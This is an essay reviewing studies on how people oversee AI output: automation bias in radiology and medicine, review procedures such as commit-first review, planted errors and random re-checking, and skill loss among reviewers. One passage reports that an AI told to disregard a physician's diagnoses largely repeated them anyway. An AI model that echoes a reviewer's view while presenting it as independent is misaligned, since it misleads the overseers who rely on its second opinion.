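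The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it was a 2019 image classifier that was given only the X-ray. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

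The radiologists did have useful information to add. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, made their estimates more accurate, and a statistical model that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's prediction was more accurate than the AI alone. But the radiologists combined their own information with the AI's prediction badly, and the researchers identified two mistakes in how they did it.

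The first was giving the AI too little weight. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88, where 1 is full weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough evidence to multiply those odds by 4. She should move to even odds, or 50%. Using the estimated weights as powers, her new odds are (1/4)^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 0.42, which is a probability of only 30%.

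A radiologist who adjusts too little toward the AI's prediction underuses good evidence, but she still moves in the right direction, so this mistake can't explain why some predictions made radiologists worse. The second mistake can explain it, because radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have some problem, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 30%. Because that is well above 10%, she treats it as further evidence, and with the estimated weights she raises her own estimate to about 40%. If the AI detected nothing she had missed, she should have stayed at 30%.

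The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI's predicted chance of a problem was between 20% and 60%, seeing the prediction raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the same information would have lowered them. Anyone who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation could make this mistake. For example, a manager who suspects that a price rise reduced sales learns little when an AI that has read her notes suggests the same thing.

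Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should judge each X-ray for one of the problems, cloudy areas in the lungs: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If missing a problem is serious enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. The AI should decide the rest alone. Showing radiologists the prediction would be much more useful if they combined the evidence correctly, so this recommendation applies to radiologists who make these mistakes, and training might change it.

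### What happens across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

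The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments shows the contrast well, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
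| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also play a part. By definition, R minus Ω equals the AI's accuracy minus people's. For the hotel reviews, R was 18 points larger than Ω, so someone who overruled the AI without knowing when it was wrong would usually lower accuracy. For the birds, Ω was 8 points larger than R, so people risked less by mostly keeping their own answers.

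The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations fell short when people chose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers usually do. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average result was positive, but there were too few studies to rule out chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence suggests the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, using almost entirely different studies. Their AI agents found the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 of a standard deviation, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

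The second figure is less certain, because it comes from only 171 results in which researchers had also tested the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The studies also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, which fits the radiology findings. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

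Which of the two comparisons matters depends on an organisation's options. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, it matters whether the doctor does better with AI than without it, and on average people do. If the AI could decide alone, adding a reviewer to improve accuracy makes sense only if the pair is more accurate than the AI alone.

### Sharing out mammograms in Sweden

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI first estimated each woman's risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk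 mammograms and two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The AI also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that emerged between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

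AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

The last row shows the trial's main outcome, chosen because cancers that emerge between screenings include those that radiologists overlooked. Gommers and colleagues wanted to show that AI support would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20% but did not establish that the rate had fallen.

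The trial can't isolate why AI helped here when it didn't improve the average radiologist's reading of chest X-rays, because the AI and the task were different. But the Swedish programme also used the AI to decide where a second reader would be most useful, which doesn't depend on a radiologist knowing how much weight to give its prediction. In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach also did better than conventional reading.

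The Swedish trial shows that radiologists using AI can match or outperform two radiologists working without it. It doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI's accuracy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. Researchers could estimate this without relying on AI alone for anyone's care, by choosing a cut-off for the AI's risk scores and checking which women later turned out to have cancer. They could then fill in the same four cells as for Shi and colleagues' questions, including the cancers that only the radiologists found.

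## Review procedures that keep the reviewer's own judgement

The Swedish screening programme used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. An organisation can also change what reviewers do before they approve an answer, for instance by having them work out their own answer first, warning them, or planting deliberate mistakes to test them. These procedures differ a good deal in cost and in how well researchers have tested them.

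### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In commit-first review, the reviewer records her own answer before seeing the AI's, then decides whether to change hers. The aim is to stop the AI's answer from becoming the starting point for her thinking. Psychologists class this as cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgements so that people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

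*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

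| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with cognitive forcing must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The three kinds of forcing gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked a design, the worse they tended to do on questions the AI got wrong.

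Professionals may behave differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. A red triangle marked every finding the AI rated at 60% or higher.

Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those rated just above it. Those who answered before seeing the triangles reported 25% and 40%. Some of the jump may reflect real differences between the findings, but the triangle seems to have had more influence on those who saw it from the start. Both groups were about equally accurate (91% and 90%), and less accurate than the AI (94%). Answering first took no longer on average.

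*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 US physicians did better when they saw an analysis from a customised GPT-4 before or after assessing a case themselves. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85% on written cases. The other group scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

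The AI scored 87% alone, much better than the unaided physicians, so its influence on physicians mostly helped. The trial is therefore good evidence that commit-first review can waste some of a strong AI's help. It is weak evidence about how well physicians would catch the AI's mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant errors in its advice.

Physicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they assessed it themselves before seeing the AI's answer, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. Radiologists have had the same concern about the extra time with older software. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, several studies found that using the software from the start was faster than reading the scan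 alone first, with only slightly poorer performance. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* suggests that having to read each scan twice may explain why lung screening was slow to adopt such software.

### Keeping the first answer, or losing it

In commit-first review, where reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer, they may anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's, simply because they gave it. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists changed only about 5% of their diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

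Confidence makes people less willing to change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. This held after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right. One more point of confidence would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%.

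But people can also give up a good first answer too easily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

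The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and chose whether to confirm or modify it. Only 43% were then right, not clearly better than the 34% of people who had confirmed or modified it without judging first. Few of them adopted the AI's view outright, but 32 of the 74 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, apparently compromising between the AI's view and their own. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, the advantage of judging first also disappeared once people saw the AI's wrong assessment.

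Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried interrupting people only when they disagreed with the AI. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one part of the experiment, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the verdict only if it differed from theirs. These rates follow from the published figures:

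| | Verdict shown from the start | Own answer first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| Right when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 72% | 62% |
| Right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People caught a smaller share of the AI's mistakes here when they answered first. On the pairs the AI got wrong, their first answers matched its mistake 26% of the time, so no disagreement alerted them to a problem. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched from the right answer to its wrong one 16% of the time. The overall difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each part. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement with the AI as a sign that a case needs no further attention.

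An organisation that uses commit-first review should therefore keep each reviewer's first answer. If that answer differs from the AI's, the organisation can send the case to another person who has no answer to defend, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, instead of relying on the reviewer to revise her own.

A review procedure should also keep the reviewer's first answer from the AI. In a sample of their cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it hadn't been given them and 48% of the time when it had, even though it had been told to disregard what the physician wrote. A reviewer who gives a chatbot her own view and asks for a second opinion may get an answer that just repeats hers.

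### Warnings and ratings

Warnings take less effort because the reviewer only has to read them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Participants only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI offered suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Participants were less likely to follow its errors when told that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong than when told that 80% were right, although the two statements mean the same thing.

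A more general warning also helped, making people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later when they worked without it. But in the third experiment, people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI. They could have avoided these errors by looking at the colours, so the warning evidently didn't get them to look every time.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, then saw an AI's advice either on its own or with one of three measures meant to improve how they used it. The measures could reduce over-reliance, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to follow the advice and when to reject it.

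More specific prompts may do better. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that adds prompts to an AI's text to encourage people to check it line by line. In a study with 16 users, the tool helped them filter out false claims, but they needed more time and effort, as one would expect if they were actually checking.

The best evidence for a light intervention comes from a second trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

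In half the trial, physicians received a behavioural nudge, a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose. They saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Each recommendation also came with an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three other AI models. The control group saw only the recommendations.

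Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the nudge group 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning. The plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the nudge probably helped, but the benefit could have been small.

It is less clear whether the nudge preserved the physicians' own judgement. A traffic light based on three other models is a second opinion as well as a reminder to pay attention, so a physician could do better just by trusting green recommendations and ignoring red ones. The trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately. The errors were also deliberate, which may have made them easier for other models to detect. Shi and colleagues found that AI models often share their natural mistakes, so a shared mistake could get a green light.

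### Planting errors

Airports test security staff by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If a screener flags the weapon, the software shows her that it was a test, and if she doesn't, it shows her what she missed. An organisation could test the reviewers of AI output in the same way, by mixing in some answers it knows are wrong.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 accounting entries a month, 10 of them wrong, and a manager plants another 40 wrong ones. Nearly 5% of the entries the bookkeeper reviews are now wrong, instead of 1%. Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for tools missed fewer of them when they were more common, so she should catch more of the real errors. She also learns immediately when she has missed a planted error, feedback she would rarely get in ordinary review. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback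 and pay.

Planted errors also let the manager measure the bookkeeper's catch rate. If she finds 30 of the 40, her catch rate is 75%. If she also finds 6 real errors, the manager can estimate that there were 6 ÷ 0.75, or 8, and that she missed 2. This estimate is rough with only 40 planted errors, because finding 30 is consistent with a long-run catch rate of about 60% to 86%.

The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most misspelt numbers but missed most breaches of the reporting rules, so a manager who planted only swapped digits would think the bookkeeper was much better than she is. Kokje and colleagues used very easy planted errors, pairing a man's face with a woman's and showing an AI verdict that they matched. Errors this easy can identify people who aren't paying attention, but they can't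 show whether someone who passes would notice a subtle mistake.

Someone also has to invent the errors and remove any the bookkeeper misses before the company pays a fictional supplier. People who expect more errors tend to raise more false alarms, so the bookkeeper may reject more correct entries. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images, and the effect may be smaller when people check a long report.

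### Redoing a random sample

An organisation can estimate how often an AI is wrong by picking some cases at random, having someone work them out from the evidence without seeing the AI's answers, and comparing the two sets of answers.

The number of cases needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an error rate p and a margin of error m, the usual approximation for 95% confidence is

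n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

If the true error rate is 2% and the organisation wants to estimate it to within 1 percentage point, it needs a sample of about 750 cases (n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²).

| Cases redone | AI errors expected | Likely range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0% to about 5% |
| 750 | 15 | 1% to 3% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% to 2.5% |

A sample of 100 cases is too small to be much use. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the sample has a 13% chance of containing no errors, which would make the AI look perfect, and a 14% chance of containing four or more, which would make it look at least twice as bad as it is. About 750 cases would be enough for most practical decisions, and that number is much the same whether the AI handles 10,000 cases a year or a million. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 125 hours, which could be spread over a year at about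 15 cases a week. However, a weekly sample that small would be slow to reveal a sudden change in the error rate.

The person redoing the cases will make mistakes too. If she gets 3% of the 750 wrong, that adds about 22 disagreements to the 15 caused by the AI, and somebody has to settle all 37. When she and the AI make the same mistake, no disagreement appears and the estimate comes out too low. Breast screening programmes accept a much larger workload. Two radiologists typically interpret every case independently, and disagreements go to arbitration (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*).

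Redoing a sample doesn't correct the cases outside it, but it does show whether the organisation can afford to review them lightly.

### Rebuilding the argument from memory

Before approving an AI's answer, a reviewer can also close it and write out the argument from memory. She then compares her version with the original and returns to the evidence wherever she got stuck. This should help when a fluent explanation has made her feel she understands more than she does.

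The evidence for rebuilding an AI's argument is indirect. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, explaining everyday mechanisms reduced people's misplaced confidence in their understanding, and rebuilding an AI's argument may well do the same. But the experiments measured how well people thought they understood, not how many errors they caught, so whether rebuilding the argument helps reviewers catch more errors is an open question.

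The headteacher could reproduce the AI's whole argument about the homework scheme and still overlook the easier exam, so she would do better to write down another possible explanation as well. That takes several minutes per answer, which is reasonable for a school's annual review but not for hundreds of invoices.

### Whether awareness is enough

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. Developers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date of this requirement for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI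 built into regulated products. The dates that now apply may therefore differ from those in the original Act.

Knowing about automation bias helps, but the evidence suggests it isn't enough. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had learned to evaluate AI critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The participants whom Vicente and Matute warned did worse than people without AI. All 72 physicians in the nudge trial had AI training, so any effect of the accuracy figures and traffic lights was in addition to that of the training.

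Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. An organisation could train its staff about automation bias and then give them a screen with two buttons, one to confirm the AI's assessment and one to modify it. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia use a system much like this, called RisCanvi, to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Most of its assessments may be correct negative ones, so the agreement rate doesn't prove over-reliance, but it is a good reason to look more closely.

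Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether they did this much more easily than whether they were aware of their own bias.

### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | Original work it restores | Evidence | Main cost |
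|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-first review | All of it, if the reviewer makes a serious attempt | Several experiments, some with professionals; it can improve catch rates, but final accuracy changes little | A second round of work, though measured delays were small |
| General warnings | None directly | Three experiments found some protection, but not enough to match people without AI | Almost none |
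| Ratings for each answer | None directly, but they show where to look | One randomised trial found a gain of 7.6 points | Running other AI models |
| Planted errors | None directly, but they encourage closer checking | Good for image searches, indirect for written answers | Creating and removing errors; more false alarms |
| Redoing a random sample | All of it, on a small share of cases | The statistics are reliable if the cases are random and someone settles disagreements | About 125 hours for 750 ten-minute cases |
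| Rebuilding from memory | The explanation, but not the search for alternatives | Indirect | Several minutes per answer |

An organisation can combine these procedures. The bookkeeper's manager might plant a few errors each month and ask a colleague to redo 15 entries a week. Councillors considering free buses have only one decision to make, so they would probably gain more by listing their own options and the cost of each before opening the AI's memo.

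## Whether reviewers keep the skill that reviewing needs

A colleague who redoes 15 of the AI's accounting entries a week has to know how to enter an invoice. If everyone in the office only approves the AI's entries, after some years there may be nobody left who knows. The worry has three steps:

1. Reviewing work well takes some of the same skill as doing it.
2. People gain that skill, and keep it, by doing the work.
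3. When an AI does the work and people review it, they do less of it themselves.

If all three are true, reviewers will gradually get worse at reviewing. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983. Anthropic (2025) calls this problem the "paradox of supervision" in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a study of its own engineers and researchers.

The argument applies both to an experienced bookkeeper, who might lose the skill, and to a trainee, who might never acquire it. Most of the experiments are about people in the trainee's position.

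### What people report about their own work

Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of staff using its coding tool. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. One estimated that more than 70% of their job had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Another said that tracking down difficult bugs by hand used to teach them how the system works, because they read a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant to the bug. They no longer learn this way because Claude goes straight to the problem.

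The study recorded what people said and how they used Claude, but it didn't test how well they could write or review code. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who work mainly with information. They said their effort had moved from finding information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. Software engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) similarly report that, with AI, they break problems into parts less, use debugging tools less and read documentation less.

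These reports are fairly good evidence for step 3, because people know roughly how they spend their time. They are weaker evidence that anyone's skills have declined. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply through AI than through reading and trial and error. One expected never to program as well as someone who had grown up without it. They may be right, but they can't observe how much they would have learned without AI.

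### Producing an answer and reading one

Psychologists have good evidence for a simple version of step 2. People remember material better when they produce it than when they read it, which is called the generation effect. If one group reads the word "alcohol" and another completes it from "ALC-H-L", the second group will usually remember it better. *The generation effect* (2007) combined 445 results from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, a later review of 310 experiments by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, found larger benefits.

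In many of these experiments, each person produces some words and reads others. Comparing people who only produce with people who only read is closer to comparing workers with reviewers. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* reports that the average benefit of producing in the 2007 review was 0.28 when separate groups produced and read, and 0.50 when each person did both. With a benefit of 0.28, the average person who produced the material would remember it better than about 61% of those who read it.

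The generation effect is also larger for simple tasks such as completing words and doing easy sums, according to *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*. Noticing that a contract lacks a clause is very different from remembering a word, so the effect makes step 2 plausible but does not prove it.

### Taking the AI away

A more direct test is to let some people learn with AI, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used the programming language Python every week, but none knew Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Then everyone took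 a quiz without AI.

Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had written the code by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose a mistake, as a reviewer of AI code must. The researchers suspect that people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

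Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the AI and sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
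| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the people who worked by hand. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two people in the top row handed the writing to the AI, much as those in the fourth row did, but then did something close to careful review. The 86% is weak evidence because it comes from only two people. People also chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who ask a lot of questions may learn more with any tool.

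Students who use AI can look much more capable than they are. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey maths problems to practise on, then an exam without AI. During practice, one group could use an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, another used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had only their notes and textbook.

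Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot, and 127% higher with the tutoring version, than among students who never had AI. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who never had AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. A teacher who had seen only the practice grades would have expected both AI groups to do much better on the exam than the students without AI.

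Some of the harm may have come from bad teaching. The Hechinger Report notes that the ordinary chatbot answered only half of the problems correctly, while the researchers gave the tutoring version the right solutions. A better AI might do less harm, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) still found harm when the AI was GPT-5 and had the solutions to the maths problems. In three randomised experiments, people practised for about ten minutes with or without AI, then tried three problems without it. They could skip any problem.

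| | Solved after practising alone | Solved after practising with AI | Skipped after practising alone | Skipped after practising with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

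Part of that gap came from people giving up. In the second experiment, people who had practised alone solved about 83% of the problems they attempted, and those who had practised with AI solved about 79%. Nobody earned more for right answers, and the AI was removed without warning, so some people may have been unwilling to carry on, which would be a loss of effort more than of skill. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised alone.

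A newer experiment gives weaker evidence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people arranged six objects in order using clues. For 20 minutes in the middle, some could pay a small price for an AI to place an object correctly, some could pay a higher price, and the rest had no AI. Between the first and last stages, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups passed only a lenient statistical test, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end.

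Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help. Once the researchers allowed for this, how often people asked for help made no clear difference. This fits the idea that AI does harm by replacing practice, but people who persist longer may be better learners anyway.

In all these four studies, people were learning or practising a task, often by getting the AI to do it. This differs from spending months reviewing finished answers in a job you already know.

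### Endoscopists after AI arrived

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

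Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI was the cause, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they were looking less carefully whether or not the AI was on, or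 perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. That sounds more like complacency than forgetting, and an employer might reverse it more quickly.

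A longer study at a single Japanese centre found no decline. The journal editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and compared more than 4,700 examinations of similar patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even without AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The AI's developers were among the researchers, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

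A reply in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questions whether the adenoma count is the right measure. In Okumura and colleagues' data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. The AI may have drawn their attention to trivial growths. The patients may also have differed in ways the matching missed, since this was not a randomised trial. But if the reply is right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

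### Skills that people can afford to lose

One Anthropic engineer agreed that their coding skills were fading, but added, "I just don't need them anymore!" Others compared AI with earlier changes in programming. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand. Most now use languages that do it automatically and have lost a deep understanding of how it works.

That reply works well for skills that people use neither in their work nor in reviewing it. Programmers can safely forget how memory works because they seldom need to check how the language handles it. But engineers do check Claude's code, and one at Anthropic worried less about losing the ability to write code than about being unable to supervise the AI safely. A security engineer there remembered Claude proposing a clever but dangerous solution, the kind that only someone with experience would recognise as a problem.

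The reply gets stronger as AI improves. If a model were as accurate as the newer one in Agarwal and colleagues' calculations, losing the skill to review it would reduce accuracy only slightly, though an organisation would still need somebody who could tell if the model got worse.

Some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that people who never master fractions will struggle to learn algebra, even though a calculator can add fractions for them. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers in the Turkish experiment, similarly says in Knowledge at Wharton that students who use AI as a crutch may not build the basic skills they need to use it well later.

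### What reviewing can teach

Reviewing is also practice, and how much it teaches probably depends on what the reviewer does. People remember material better after being tested on it than after studying it again, and *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014) found that the benefit is larger when they have to recall the answer than when they only recognise it. Approving an AI's answer is mostly recognition, so closing the answer and rebuilding its argument from memory, which requires recall, should teach the reviewer more.

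People may also need some existing skill to learn from an AI's output. That would explain why the stronger endoscopists in Japan improved and the weaker ones didn't. But beginners can set themselves strict rules. *Verification-Conditioned Use* describes a junior developer with a year's experience who said they never used a function without understanding why it was there.

Learning this way takes time, however. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the five people who had the AI write code and also sought explanations took about 24 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for people who wrote the code by hand. If that pattern holds more widely, an employer can have trainees learn from AI or work much faster with it, but may struggle to get both.

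### How long the effects last

Shen and Tamkin, like Liu and colleagues, tested people minutes after they used AI. The effects might disappear after a day of working alone, or they might build up over years.

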